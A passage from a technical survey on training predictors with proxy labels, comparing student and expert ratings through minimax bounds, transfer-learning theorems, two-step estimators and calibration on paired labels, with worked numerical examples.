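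*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) gives a version for linear regression in which f* need not be linear. Training on the proxy raises the mean squared error by at least the mean squared difference between the best linear fit to the proxy and the best linear fit to the true outcome. Labelling error that is uncorrelated with the features and the true outcome has an effect that disappears as the sample grows. When the errors are correlated, adding a feature can make predictions of the true outcome worse, a result Mikhaeil and colleagues take from earlier work by Zanger-Tishler and co-authors. This happens when, given the other features, the new one is positively related to the proxy and negatively related to the true outcome, or the reverse. Their example uses arrests as a proxy for crime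 and the level of policing in a neighbourhood as the feature. A company with only proxy labels would see no sign of the problem, because the extra feature improves the fit to those labels.

### When direct training overtakes the proxy

Direct training has no floor. If f* is linear in the same 100 features and σ² = 1, its error of about σ²d/n matches the 0.05 from unlimited student ratings at

n ≈ σ²d/δ² = 100/0.05 = 2,000 expert ratings

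This figure uses the rate with a constant of 1, but the exact number for Gaussian features is 2,101. With fewer expert ratings than that, the company gets a better guarantee from unlimited student ratings, and with more it should ignore the student ratings. A proxy with half the mismatch would remain the better choice up to about 4,000 expert ratings.

In practice, the supply of student ratings is finite, which lowers the crossover. With 40,000 student ratings, the proxy route has an error of 0.055, which direct training matches with about 1,920 expert ratings. If a student rating again costs a tenth as much as an expert rating, the proxy route is cheaper for ε = 0.1. It needs 4,101 student ratings, which cost as much as 410 expert ratings, while direct training needs 1,101 expert ratings. The proxy route becomes more expensive closer to the floor. For ε = 0.06, it needs 20,101 student ratings,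 which cost as much as 2,010 expert ratings, while direct training needs only 1,768.

The comparison covers only the two pure strategies. A company with a few hundred expert ratings could instead use them to learn a correction to the student score.

### Knowledge about the true score

The company may know something about f* that rules out one of the mirror images. Suppose expert opinion is linear in the 100 features, but students also give extra credit for bold headings, which are uncorrelated with all 100. Fitting a linear function of the 100 features to the student ratings removes the effect of the headings. If that effect accounts for 0.03 of the 0.05 mismatch, the remaining error is 0.02. Direct training would need about 5,000 expert ratings to match it.

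Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a general version of this. They wanted to explain experiments by Burns and co-authors, in which GPT-4, fine-tuned on labels from the much weaker GPT-2, outperformed GPT-2 on the true labels, though it did not do as well as GPT-4 trained on true labels. Their theorem assumes that f* lies in a known convex class, meaning that the class contains every weighted average of its members. Let f̄ be the function in the class closest to g*. Then

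‖f̄ − f*‖² ≤ δ² − ‖f̄ − g*‖²

The last term is the misfit, the part of the proxy score that the class cannot reproduce. Because f̄ is the closest point to g* in a convex set, the directions from f̄ to g* and from f̄ to f* form an angle of at least 90 degrees, so the two squared distances add up to at most δ². This theorem has exact constants but assumes unlimited proxy labels. For a finite sample of noiseless proxy labels, Charikar and colleagues add error terms that shrink only as m^(−1/4).

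A company can estimate the misfit without any expert ratings, since it depends only on the fitted function and the proxy. The theorem is consistent with the floor, because if g* + δh and g* − δh both belong to the convex class, so does their midpoint, g*. The misfit is then zero, and the full δ² remains. Students produce errors of this kind when they overvalue one of the 100 features that experts also use, such as length.

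*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to other losses, including cross-entropy, which is common in classification. It is less clear whether the result describes the fine-tuning of real language models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) objects that nobody has explained why fine-tuning should find the closest function in a convex class. It proposes instead that a large student model approximates an average over the possible teachers. Averaging would then reduce errors peculiar to one teacher, but not those shared by all of them.

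### Correlation and rescaling

Reports on proxies often give a correlation instead of a mean squared distance. Let ρ be the correlation between f*(X) and g*(X). The best rescaling of the proxy score, a + b·g*(X), uses the slope b = Cov(f*, g*)/Var(g*) and an intercept that makes the averages agree. Substituting these values leaves

min over a and b of E[(f*(X) − a − b·g*(X))²] = Var(f*)(1 − ρ²)

This is an exact identity. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 1 − 0.81 = 19% of the variance of f* unexplained, and a correlation of 0.7 leaves 51%. If Var(f*) = 1 and the company wants ε = 0.05, the correlation must be at least 0.975, even with unlimited student ratings and the ideal rescaling.

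For the four answers in the earlier table, ρ is 0.60 and the best rescaling is 0.83 + 0.67g*. This rescaling reduces the mismatch only from 1.25 to 1.04, because the mismatch came from how the students judged two of the answers, not from how they used the scale. The fluent answer with the wrong dose still scores 3.5, above the short correct answer at 2.8.

The company cannot determine a and b from the student ratings alone, but it could if it already knew ρ and the mean and variance of expert scores, perhaps from an earlier project. The error floor would then be Var(f*)(1 − ρ²). The mirror-image argument shows that the company could not get below this floor, because with an h that has mean zero and is uncorrelated with g*, both candidates fit everything the company knows.

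The correlation between individual ratings is a poor substitute for ρ because noise pulls it down. If f* and g* both have variance 1, and expert and student ratings carry independent noise of variance 1, a ρ of 0.9 appears as a correlation of only 0.45 between single ratings. (Some definitions of reward hacking also rest on the correlation between true and proxy scores, but they concern what happens when a system maximises the proxy.)

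### Ranking and square loss

A proxy can rank every answer correctly and still have a large square loss. Take five equally likely answers for which students and experts agree on the order, but students are generous in the middle of the scale:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert score, f* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Student score, g* | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |

The mismatch is (0 + 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0)/5 = 0.45. The correlation is 0.95, so the best straight-line rescaling reduces the error to 0.195. The remaining error comes from the students' nonlinear use of the scale. All three figures are exact. If the company only wants to show each patient the best available answer, it can ignore this mismatch, because any increasing function of f* selects the same answer. If it wants to withhold every answer that experts would score below 3, the student score is misleading, because answer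 B appears to pass.

Proxy scores can also be close to the target scores and still rank answers wrongly. If experts score two answers 3.00 and 3.02 and students reverse the two scores, the students' ranking is wrong, but the mean squared distance between their scores and the experts' is only 0.0004.

Classification needs even less information than ranking, because only the most likely class matters. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, prove the corresponding lower bound for classifiers trained on noisy labels, using error rate instead of square loss. If the noisy labels may favour the wrong class on up to 10% of items, no method can guarantee an excess error rate below 5% with two classes, or below 9% with ten. A second term in the bound shrinks as the sample grows. Training as though the labels were correct comes close to this limit, with an excess error rate of at most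 10% plus a shrinking term, provided the model class contains the best classifier for the noisy labels.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues measure mismatch by how far the most likely class leads its rivals under the noisy labels, relative to its lead under the true ones. This measure can rank proxies differently from ordinary distances. Suppose the true probabilities of three classes are 5%, 70% and 25%. A proxy with 10%, 60% and 30% is closer to the true probabilities, in both KL divergence and squared distance, than a proxy with 25%, 70% and 5%. But by the lead-based measure, the more distant proxy carries more information about which class is most likely.

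### Known conversions

The floor disappears if the company knows how to convert g* into f*. If it knew the students' curve in the five-answer example, it could convert a student score of 4.5 to an expert score of 4 and recover f* exactly. The lower-bound argument would no longer apply, because the mirror image of f* would be incompatible with the known curve. Errors in estimating g* still matter, and the conversion magnifies them where the curve rises slowly. Between expert scores of 3 and 5, student scores rise half as fast as expert scores, so an error of 0.1 in g* becomes an error of 0.2 in f*.

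Van Rooyen and Williamson study this situation for labels with finitely many values. They call a corruption process reconstructible if some linear transformation undoes its effect on the distribution of the data. For such processes, they show how to build a corrected loss whose expected value on corrupted data equals that of the original loss on clean data. For bounded losses, their upper bounds have the same rate in the number of labels as with clean data, but worse constants. Suppose experts judge each answer acceptable or not, and a student's label reverses the expert's verdict at random one time in five. If experts accept an answer with probability p, students accept it with probability 0.2 + 0.6p. The company can correct each student label by subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.6, which multiplies the label's variance by 1/0.6², or about 2.8. If students reversed two verdicts in five,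 the factor would be 25. If they reversed half, their labels would contain no information about the experts' verdicts, and no correction would exist.

The rule for converting a proxy into the target usually comes from outside knowledge. Mikhaeil and colleagues predict diabetes from survey data that record diagnoses as a proxy for having the disease. Their model assumes that nobody is wrongly diagnosed and that people without health insurance need more severe symptoms before they are diagnosed. The diagnosis data alone cannot determine how much more severe, so the model relies on public health research about undiagnosed diabetes. If such knowledge is limited, they recommend varying the unknown quantities to see how much the predictions change, although this does not determine the true values of those quantities.

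### The assessor experiments

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues studied assessors, which are models that predict how well another model will do on a given item. They compared training an assessor directly on the target loss, the error measure of interest, with training it on a proxy loss and converting its predictions to the target loss with a fixed formula.

They used ten regression and ten classification datasets, all tabular, with between 145 and 500,000 items. On each dataset they trained 255 configurations of tree-based models and recorded the models' errors on held-out items. They then trained assessors on 70% of those items and tested them on the rest. Four types of assessor, including linear regression and neural networks, gave similar patterns. They measured success by Spearman's rank correlation between predicted and actual losses. For each dataset, the indirect route scored +1 if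 it was significantly better than direct training, −1 if significantly worse, and 0 for a tie.

The regression losses included absolute error, squared error and a logistic error, which flattens out for large mistakes. Each had a signed version that also recorded whether the prediction was too high or too low. The table gives net scores over the ten regression datasets for assessors built with XGBoost, a method based on decision trees.

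| Proxy loss used in training | Target loss | Net score |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic error | Squared error | +8 |
| Logistic error | Absolute error | +3 |
| Signed logistic error | Signed squared error | +7 |
| Signed logistic error | Signed absolute error | +4 |
| Signed squared error | Squared error | −9 |
| Signed absolute error | Absolute error | −10 |

Indirect training beat direct training when the proxy loss gave less weight to extreme errors and an increasing function linked it to the target. It did worse when the proxy was signed and the target was not, even though the signed loss contains more information. In classification, training on the logarithmic score beat direct training for the quadratic score on eight of the ten datasets and for the spherical score on nine. The gains in correlation were often smaller than one might expect from these counts.

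Since an increasing function preserves every rank, the conversion itself cannot have changed a rank correlation, so the gains must have come from training on differently scaled labels. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that a few very large errors dominate training on squared error, and that the logistic error limits their influence. The signed losses fail because positive and negative errors cancel. If a model is as likely to be 2 too high as 2 too low, its average signed error is 0, which squares to 0, while its average squared error is 4.

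A milder version of this problem affects increasing conversions under square loss, because a formula that converts individual labels exactly may not convert their averages correctly. For example, if the absolute error on similar items is 1 or 3 with equal probability, its average is 2, which squares to 4, but the average squared error is 5. A builder who knows the formula can avoid this bias by converting each label before training, which in these experiments is the same as training on the target loss directly.

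## How much does a separate proxy sample reduce the need for true labels?

Training on student ratings alone leaves an error of up to δ², and only expert ratings can remove it. Suppose the company has m student ratings and buys n expert ratings on different answers from the same distribution. It doesn't have to learn f* from scratch, because it can write

f*(x) = g*(x) + u(x)

and use the student ratings to estimate g* and the expert ratings to estimate the difference u. How many expert ratings this saves depends mainly on how simple u is.

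### A dense difference

Suppose both scores are linear in d uncorrelated features with mean square 1, and both kinds of rating have noise variance σ². The difference is then linear too, and δ² is the sum of the squares of its d coefficients. A difference is dense if any number of these coefficients may be non-zero. If the company knows only that the sum of squares is at most δ², the minimax risk is of order

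σ²d/(n + m) + min(δ², σ²d/n)

The first term is the error in estimating d weights from all the ratings together. To derive it, suppose the company knows that f* and g* are identical. All n + m ratings then measure the same function, so by Mourtada's theorem the risk is at least σ²d/(n + m).

For the second term, suppose instead that someone reveals g*. The student ratings then add nothing, and subtracting g*(X) from each expert rating leaves u(X) plus noise. Assouad's method now applies to u, with each coefficient equal to a/2 or −a/2. The mismatch limit allows a² to be as large as 4δ²/d, and n expert ratings cannot reliably reveal the sign of a coefficient when a² is at most σ²/n. Setting a² to the smaller of these two values gives a risk of at least da²/8, which equals

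min(δ²/2, σ²d/(8n))

The minimum appears because the company can always treat u as zero, with an error of at most δ², instead of estimating it, with an error of about σ²d/n.

The real problem is at least as hard as either of these easier ones, so its risk is at least the larger of the two bounds, and hence at least half their sum. This argument loses constant factors, so it establishes only the order of the risk. A simple method attains the same order. It trains on the student ratings alone if δ² + σ²d/m is below σ²d/n, and on the expert ratings alone otherwise. When the difference is dense, combining the two samples improves on the better of these options by at most a constant factor.

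That factor may still be worth having. The company can fit one score to the expert ratings and another to the student ratings, and take a weighted average. The two fits have independent errors and the first is unbiased, so with the best weights the risk satisfies, to leading order,

1/risk = n/(σ²d) + 1/(δ² + σ²d/m)

Setting the risk to ε and solving for n gives

n = σ²d/ε − σ²d/(δ² + σ²d/m)

The student ratings replace a fixed number of expert ratings, whatever the target ε. Even an unlimited supply replaces only σ²d/δ² of them.

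When d = 100, σ² = 1 and δ² = 0.05, m = 100,000 student ratings replace about 1,960 expert ratings. The first 2,000 replace about 1,000, and the other 98,000 replace only 960 more. The table gives the number of expert ratings needed with Gaussian features, for which the constants are exact.

| Target ε | Expert ratings only | Weighted average with 100,000 student ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,101 | 141 |
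| 0.02 | 5,101 | 3,141 |
| 0.01 | 10,101 | 8,141 |
| 0.005 | 20,101 | 18,141 |

The student ratings remove nearly all of the need for expert ratings at ε = 0.05, but reaching ε = 0.01 still requires on the order of 10,000 expert ratings.

No other method could do much better. Suppose the coefficients of u are drawn from a Gaussian distribution with total variance δ², much as Mourtada drew the weights. Even a company that knew g* would then have an average risk of at least 1/(n/(σ²d) + 1/δ²), which falls to 0.01 only at n = 8,000. This lower bound is approximate because some draws exceed the mismatch limit, but it becomes more accurate as d grows. The bound from Assouad's method needs no approximation, but it only shows that the company needs at least 1,250 expert ratings.

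### Minimax theorems for linear transfer

Statisticians study this problem under the name of transfer learning, in which plentiful data from a source task help with a target task. Mousavi Kalan, Fabian and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Lower Bounds for Transfer Learning*, prove a lower bound for linear models with Gaussian features, equal noise and a dense difference. Their transfer distance is the same as δ here. For a single score and a shared feature distribution, with D = d − 1 and D at least 20, the theorem gives these bounds on the excess risk:

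| Size of the mismatch | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| δ² at least 0.69σ²D/n | σ²D/(256n) |
| In between | (δ²/100) · (1 − 0.8nδ²/(σ²D)) |
| δ² below σ²D/(2025(n + m)) | δ²/1000 + 0.006σ²D/(n + m) |

These bounds have the same order as the rate derived above. The number of student ratings doesn't appear in the first row, while in the last row a student rating is as good as an expert one. Mousavi Kalan and colleagues prove similar bounds for neural networks with one hidden layer when one of the two layers of weights is fixed and known.

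The constants are explicit but very loose. In the company's example, the bound never exceeds 0.0005, so it would not rule out reaching a risk of 0.01 without expert ratings, although the mismatch floor is 0.05. The theorem is useful for understanding how the risk depends on n, m and δ², but not for choosing sample sizes.

*A Class of Geometric Structures in Transfer Learning* (2022) allows true and proxy labels to have different noise. Like the weighted average, its lower bound combines, for each coefficient, a true-label measurement with a proxy measurement whose variance includes the squared mismatch. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 26.

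All of this assumes that students and experts rate answers from the same distribution. *Help Me Help You* (2024) proves a lower bound for linear regression when the distributions differ, even if the true and proxy scores are identical. The bound is a constant times the smaller of σ²d/n and λ₀σ²d/m, where λ₀ measures how thinly the source data cover the target's features. In the proof's construction, most source items have all features equal to zero, and each feature appears λ₀ times less often than among target items. If λ₀ = 10, the company's 100,000 student ratings give the same bound as 10,000 ratings of answers drawn from the experts' distribution.

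### A sparse difference

Students and experts may disagree about only a few features, such as the length of an answer. If u has at most s non-zero coefficients, the expert ratings only have to find and estimate those. Once g* is known, this is ordinary sparse regression, so the second term of the risk falls from σ²d/n to about σ²s·log(d)/n. With s = 5 and d = 100, the number of expert ratings needed for ε = 0.01 is about

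5 × log(100)/0.01 ≈ 2,300

with constants omitted. The slightly sharper factor log(d/s) would give about 1,500. If the company knew in advance which five features mattered, about 500 would be enough.

*Profiled Transfer Learning for High Dimensional Linear Model* (2024) proves matching upper and lower bounds at the rate s·log(p)/n, where p is the number of features, under conditions on how sparse the difference is. It also proves matching bounds at the rate h·√(log(p)/n) when the absolute values of the coefficients of u add up to at most a small h. This second rate is less useful here because, if five coefficients of 0.1 make up the mismatch of 0.05, then h = 0.5 and the rate falls to 0.01 only at about 11,500 expert ratings, more than direct training needs.

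Sparsity doesn't help if the disagreement is too large or involves too many features. *Joint-Sparse Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Multi-Output Regression* (2026) studies predicting several outcomes at once, which for the company might be the correctness and completeness of an answer. As the source and target differ more, the paper's lower bound rises to the rate for target data alone. No estimator can then improve on the order of that rate over the whole class, even if it uses every source sample.

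### Bastani's two-step estimator

Bastani proposes a method that takes advantage of a sparse difference without knowing which features are involved. The first step fits least squares to the proxy labels, which gives a list of weights v̂. The second step chooses the final weights w from the true labels alone, by minimising

(1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − w·Xᵢ)² + λ Σ |wⱼ − v̂ⱼ|

The penalty discourages departures from the proxy weights. Because it uses absolute values, it tends to leave most weights exactly at their proxy values and move only those for which the true labels give clear evidence. A large λ returns the proxy weights, and λ = 0 returns least squares on the true labels. The second step needs v̂ but not the proxy data, so a small hospital could use it with a model fitted elsewhere.

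Because v̂ has estimation error in every coefficient, the difference between the true weights and v̂ is never exactly sparse, even if u is. Much of the proof shows that the penalty still works when this difference is a sparse vector plus small errors, which is the case when m is large.

The guarantee requires that the true weights have a bounded sum of absolute values and that the proxy data identify all d proxy weights. It also requires a compatibility condition on the true data, which prevents features whose true and proxy weights differ from being nearly indistinguishable from combinations of the other features. The true data need not identify all the weights of f*, so n can be smaller than d.

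Bastani measures error by the sum of absolute errors in the weights. Up to logarithmic factors, the error of the two-step estimator is at most of order

max{sσ_Y/√n, sdσ_Z/√m}

while least squares on true labels alone has an error of order dσ_Y/√n. To reach the same error, the two-step method needs a number of true labels proportional to s² instead of d², apart from logarithms. In return, it needs many proxy labels, about s²d² in the same units. An appendix covers errors measured by the sum of squares, for which the dependence on s² becomes a dependence on s, in line with the rate in the previous subsection.

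Bastani also proves lower bounds for two common shortcuts: averaging the two fitted models, and training on both datasets with extra weight on the true labels. Neither improves on the better of the two separate fits by more than a constant factor, even when the difference is sparse. Averaging shrinks all the errors together, so it cannot fix five wrong weights while leaving the 95 correct ones unchanged. These bounds apply only to the two methods, so they aren't minimax lower bounds.

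The explicit constants in the upper bound are too large to show an advantage in the company's example. With d = 100, s = 5, unit noise and ideally behaved features, the theorem gives no guarantee for errors below about 610/√n, because its bound on the probability of exceeding them is above 1. Least squares on the expert ratings has an expected error of about 80/√n, so the case for using the method at this scale depends on experiments.

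In one simulation, Bastani used 100 features, 150 true labels and 1,000 proxy labels, all with unit noise, and averaged the results over 100 trials. When about ten of the weights differed between the proxy and true models, the two-step estimator predicted almost as well as an oracle given the difference. When all 100 differed, it predicted only slightly better than weighted training and much worse than the oracle.

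Two applications used real data and measured how well the models ranked cases:

- Expedia's hotel searches gave over 2.2 million impressions with 15 features. Models of clicks and bookings fitted to all of them had nearly the same coefficients, except that a high price discouraged bookings far more than clicks. On random subsamples of 10,000 impressions, the two-step estimator closed half the gap between the best simpler method and a model trained on all the bookings. It identified price as a source of bias in about 70% of trials.
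- For diabetes risk, the true data came from 301 patients of one healthcare provider and the proxy data from 980 patients of others, with about 100 features. The two-step estimator again did best. One feature it often corrected was a recorded diagnosis of obesity, which 5.6% of the proxy patients had but only 0.9% of the target patients, although the recorded body mass index did not differ significantly.

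The hotel data give stronger support for sparsity, because there were enough bookings to inspect the whole difference. A builder with a few hundred true labels cannot inspect it that way. In the hospital data, the difference came partly from how staff recorded diagnoses, which may have little in common with the reasons students and physicians disagree.

### A monotone conversion

The difference between two scores can depend on every feature and still be simple. Suppose students rank all answers correctly but use the scale differently from experts, so that f*(x) = ψ(g*(x)) for some unknown increasing function ψ. The company could fit g* to the student ratings and then use the expert ratings to learn ψ. Since ψ takes a single number as input, the number of features no longer affects the second step.

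Assouad's method gives the rate. This derivation omits constants and assumes that student scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1. Divide that range into K equal intervals. On the j-th interval, let a coin flip set ψ to either j/K or (j + 1)/K. Every combination of flips gives a non-decreasing function, because the highest value on one interval is the lowest on the next. Changing one flip changes ψ by 1/K on a fraction 1/K of the answers, so the squared distance is 1/K³. The expert ratings cannot reliably reveal the flip if n/K³ is about 1, so K = n^(1/3) gives the hardest case. Adding up the errors over K intervals gives

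K · (1/K³) = 1/K² = n^(−2/3)

If ψ also has a bounded slope, the company can achieve this rate by averaging the expert ratings within each interval of student scores. Isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing function, achieves it for bounded ψ without a limit on the slope. The slope of ψ still multiplies any error in the estimate of g*, as it does when the conversion is known. If the slope is at most L, this error adds about L²σ²d/m to the squared error of the final scores, or 0.001L² in the example with 100,000 student ratings.

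The table compares the forms of difference, with d = 100, σ² = 1 and g* known. It omits all constants.

| Form of the difference | Error from learning it | Expert ratings for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, δ² = 0.05 | σ²d/n | 10,000 |
| Five unknown coefficients | σ²s·log(d)/n | 2,300 |
| Monotone conversion | n^(−2/3) | 1,000 |
| Five known coefficients | σ²s/n | 500 |
| Constant offset | σ²/n | 100 |

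Monotonicity is a strong assumption because it requires the students to rank every pair of answers as the experts do, apart from ties. In the earlier table of four answers, the students placed the fluent answer with the wrong dose above the short correct one. The best monotone conversion gives both a score of 3.0 and leaves the other two unchanged. This reduces the error from 1.25 to 0.50, but no number of expert ratings can reduce it further if the conversion must be monotone.

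### Smooth scores

Cai and Pu (2024), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Regression*, drop the assumption that the scores are linear. They assume that f* and g* are smooth and that their difference is close to a polynomial of limited degree. Write η for the remaining gap, measured as an average absolute distance instead of a mean squared one. If both scores have smoothness β and m is larger than n, their upper and lower bounds match, up to logarithmic factors, at

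m^(−2β/(2β+d)) + min(η, n^(−β/(2β+d))) · n^(−β/(2β+d)) + 1/n

The first term is the error of learning a smooth function from m labels, and the last is the error of estimating the polynomial, which has a fixed number of coefficients. In the middle term, η appears to the first power because a small average gap can be concentrated in tall, narrow bumps. The true labels can fail to reveal bumps of height n^(−β/(2β+d)). If the average absolute gap is η, such bumps cover a fraction of the items equal to η divided by this height, so their mean squared size is η times the height.

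The proxy stops helping once η exceeds n^(−β/(2β+d)), because the middle term then equals the rate for true labels alone. For any fixed η above zero, this happens when n is large enough. The proxy score can be rougher than the true score without affecting the rate, and a proxy score smoother than the true score improves the rate further.

For Lipschitz scores of two features, direct training needs about 10,000 expert ratings to reach an error of 0.01. With a million student ratings and η = 0.01, the formula gives about 160 expert ratings. Both figures omit constants, and the second is not guaranteed to be enough, because the upper bound includes (log n)⁸, which exceeds 400,000 at n = 160.

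With Cai and Pu's method, a biased proxy can still be safe to use. The method fits a rough score to half of the true labels and draws a confidence band around it. It then fits a more precise score to the proxy labels and adds a polynomial correction chosen with the other half of the true labels. Wherever the corrected score leaves the band, the method replaces it with the nearest edge of the band. A large error in the proxy therefore can't move the final score far from what the true labels support.

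In simulations with one feature, 200 true labels and 600 proxy labels, Cai and Pu added a spike to the proxy score and gradually widened it. The method clearly beat direct training when the spike was narrow, but had no advantage at the widest spike, where η was 0.015. In another simulation with 200 true labels, the benefit of more proxy labels levelled off beyond about 2,400. Both patterns agree with the theory.

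### Learning a low-dimensional adapter

A student's response may contain more useful information than a single number. Zhu and colleagues study policies, which here means language models that assign to each question a probability distribution over answers. The true policy reflects the preferences of an experienced doctor and the proxy policy those of a student doctor. They give four conditions under which a large set of student preferences reduces the number of expert preferences needed:

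1. Shared level sets: the true policy responds identically to two questions if and only if the proxy policy does.
2. Image inclusion: every distribution over answers that the true policy produces is one that the proxy policy produces for some question.
3. Finite-dimensional encoding: a list of D numbers can encode all these distributions, and small changes in the list correspond to small changes in the distribution and vice versa.
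4. Lipschitz dependence: if the proxy policy responds similarly to two questions, so does the true policy, with the change in the true response at most a fixed multiple of the change in the proxy response.

The first condition generalises the idea behind ψ: the student's response to a question determines the expert's, so a function can convert one into the other. The second and third conditions allow both policies to share a code of D numbers, and the fourth prevents the conversion from changing too abruptly to be learned.

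In Theorem 3, Zhu and colleagues split the proxy policy into an encoder, which turns a question into a short code, and a decoder, which turns the code into a distribution over answers. The true policy uses the same encoder and decoder but adds an adapter between them, a function that maps codes to codes. Training first fits the encoder and decoder to the proxy preferences, then freezes both and fits the adapter to the true preferences. In the doctor example, the student data teach the model to recognise symptoms and phrase advice, and the expert data teach it which advice goes with which symptoms.

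Theorem 5 gives a number of true preferences that is enough for the second stage. Leaving out a constant, a logarithmic factor and a term for the failure probability, it is

(D/ε²) · (96K√D/ε)^D

Here K combines the Lipschitz constants of the decoder and the adapter, and ε is the largest allowed gap between the loss on the training preferences and on new ones, not the excess risk under square loss. Theorem 6 gives the corresponding number for learning the true policy without proxy data. It has a similar form, but the exponent is D′, the dimension of a general-purpose representation of questions, instead of D. Zhu and colleagues assume that D′ is much larger than D.

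The requirement grows exponentially with the dimension, as in the earlier table for Lipschitz scores. With ε = 0.1 and K = 1, the expression above is about 96,000 for D = 1 and 370 million for D = 2. Without proxy data, the expression in Theorem 6 exceeds 10³⁴ for ten dimensions, even under favourable assumptions. A company cannot use either theorem to decide how many expert preferences to collect.

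The four conditions are sufficient for the reduction, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. Both theorems give upper bounds on the number of labels required, although they use the symbol Ω, which usually marks a lower bound. The two-stage method has a much better guarantee than direct learning, but direct learning may not need as many labels as Theorem 6 allows. A minimax comparison would require a lower bound for direct learning. Theorem 5 also assumes that the first stage recovers the encoder and decoder exactly, so it leaves out the effect of having finitely many proxy labels.

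Whether the conditions are plausible depends on what the proxy raters know. Zhu and colleagues argue that student doctors may satisfy the first because basic training teaches them which details of a case matter, whereas crowd workers without medical knowledge probably would not. Their example suggests that even students might fail. An expert orders further tests for a patient with morning headaches, which can be a sign of a tumour, while the student blames stress. If the student would give the same advice for headaches at any other time of day, two questions have the same proxy response but different true responses. No adapter can separate these questions, because nothing in the student data trains the encoder to distinguish them.

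A language model rarely responds to two different questions in exactly the same way, so the first condition could hold simply because every response is unique. The fourth condition then becomes the difficulty. If the student's responses to the two headaches differ only slightly and the expert's differ greatly, the Lipschitz constant must be very large, and Theorem 5 raises it to the power D. Image inclusion can also fail, for instance if experts sometimes recommend a specialist treatment that no student suggests. The December 2024 preprint left empirical tests to later work.

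### When the size or form of the difference is unknown

The company will rarely know δ², and a wrong guess can make using the student ratings worse than ignoring them. Suppose it has 10,000 expert ratings and 100,000 student ratings in the dense example, and chooses the weights of its average as if δ² were 0.01 when it is 0.05. To leading order, its error is then 0.0143, compared with 0.0084 with the correct weights and 0.0100 without the student ratings.

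Holding back some expert ratings can prevent most of this loss. In the simulations, Bastani set aside 30% of the true labels and chose λ by the prediction error on them, which doesn't require knowing δ² or s. Cai and Pu's method doesn't use η, and a second version also chooses the smoothness levels from held-back labels, with the same guaranteed rate and logarithmic factors as the first. So not knowing the size of the difference doesn't have to change the rate, though it uses up some of the expert ratings.

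If the company does not know the form of the difference and cannot rule out a dense one, its class of problems includes dense ones, so the minimax risk for that class is at least the dense rate. A method such as Bastani's may do well with 2,300 expert ratings if the difference turns out to be sparse, but the company cannot guarantee this in advance and would have to plan for roughly 8,000.

The consequences of a wrong assumption also depend on the method. The two-step estimator can move every weight if λ is small enough, so with enough expert ratings it recovers f* even when the difference is dense. With a monotone conversion or a frozen encoder, more expert ratings cannot make up for a wrong assumption. If experts can tell two kinds of answer apart and students cannot, the best correction based on the student score alone still has an error equal to the average variance of f* among answers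 with the same student score. To remove that error, the company must make the correction depend on the answer itself, which again takes enough expert ratings to learn a function of many features.

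## What changes when the same items carry both labels?

Suppose the company now has experts rate n of the answers that students have already rated, while many more answers have only a student rating. In this section, m counts only the answers without an expert rating, so students rate n + m answers in total.

### Calibrating individual ratings

The paired answers let the company learn the conversion μ*(x, z) = E[Y | X = x, Z = z]. Take answers that share one list of features. Suppose students give a quarter of them a 2 and the rest a 4, and experts give the first group 2.6 on average and the second 3.4. The true score is then

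f*(x) = ¼ × 2.6 + ¾ × 3.4 = 3.2

The student average of 3.5 is too high, but this does no harm once each rating has been converted. The same averaging works for any proxy:

f*(x) = E[μ*(x, Z) | X = x]

Su and colleagues build a two-step method on this identity:

1. Using the n answers with both ratings, fit a function μ̂(x, z) to the expert ratings by least squares.
2. On the other m answers, replace each student rating z by μ̂(x, z). Then choose the function f of x alone that minimises (1 − λ) × [average of (μ̂(X, Z) − f(X))² over the m answers] + λ × [average of (Y − f(X))² over the n answers].

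The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the method trains directly on expert ratings, and at λ = 0 the second step uses only calibrated student ratings. Setting λ = n/(n + m) gives every answer the same weight and makes the method the same as the square-loss version of PAST, an earlier method from *Prediction Aided by Surrogate Training* (Xia and Wainwright, 2024). The finished score does not need a student rating as an input.

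The method saves expert ratings when μ* is a simpler function than f*, even though μ* has one more input and the company has to learn it from the same n labels. For example, if students always agree with experts, μ*(x, z) is just z, however complicated f* is.

Some calibration errors are also harmless. Xia and Wainwright prove an upper bound on the distance between the final score and f*, with three terms. The first is the error of training on n + m true labels, the second is a fluctuation term that is usually smaller, and the third is three times the distance between f* and the average of μ̂(x, Z) over the student ratings that an answer would receive. If μ̂ is 0.5 too high after a lenient rating and 0.5 too low after a strict one, and the two are equally common for every x, the errors cancel in that average. Rounding the calibrated ratings can add errors that don't cancel. If μ̂ is 3.4 for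 every answer of some kind and the company rounds it to 3, the final score for those answers is off by 0.4. Xia and Wainwright show the same effect for yes-or-no labels, where rounding a probability of 0.6 to "yes" distorts the fitted probabilities.

### A lower bound for paired labels

Let β_out be the smoothness of f* and β_in the smoothness of μ*, in the sense used earlier for smooth scoring functions. With d features, the corresponding exponents are

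r_out = 2β_out/(2β_out + d)

r_in = 2β_in/(2β_in + d + 1)

and r* is the larger of the two. The exponent r_out describes learning f* directly, and r_in describes learning μ*, whose extra input accounts for the d + 1. Theorem 4 of Su and colleagues states that

minimax risk ≥ c · (n^(−r*) + (n + m)^(−r_out))

for a constant c that they leave unspecified. The class of problems limits the roughness of both functions and the size of the noise. It doesn't limit the mismatch δ², which is why δ² is absent from the bound.

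The second term comes from problems where the company already knows the conversion and it is a straight line, μ*(x, z) = b + az with a ≠ 0. Then f* = b + a·g*, so learning f* amounts to learning g*. All n + m student ratings help with that, and the expert ratings add no further information. The rate is therefore the usual one for learning a function of smoothness β_out from n + m labels.

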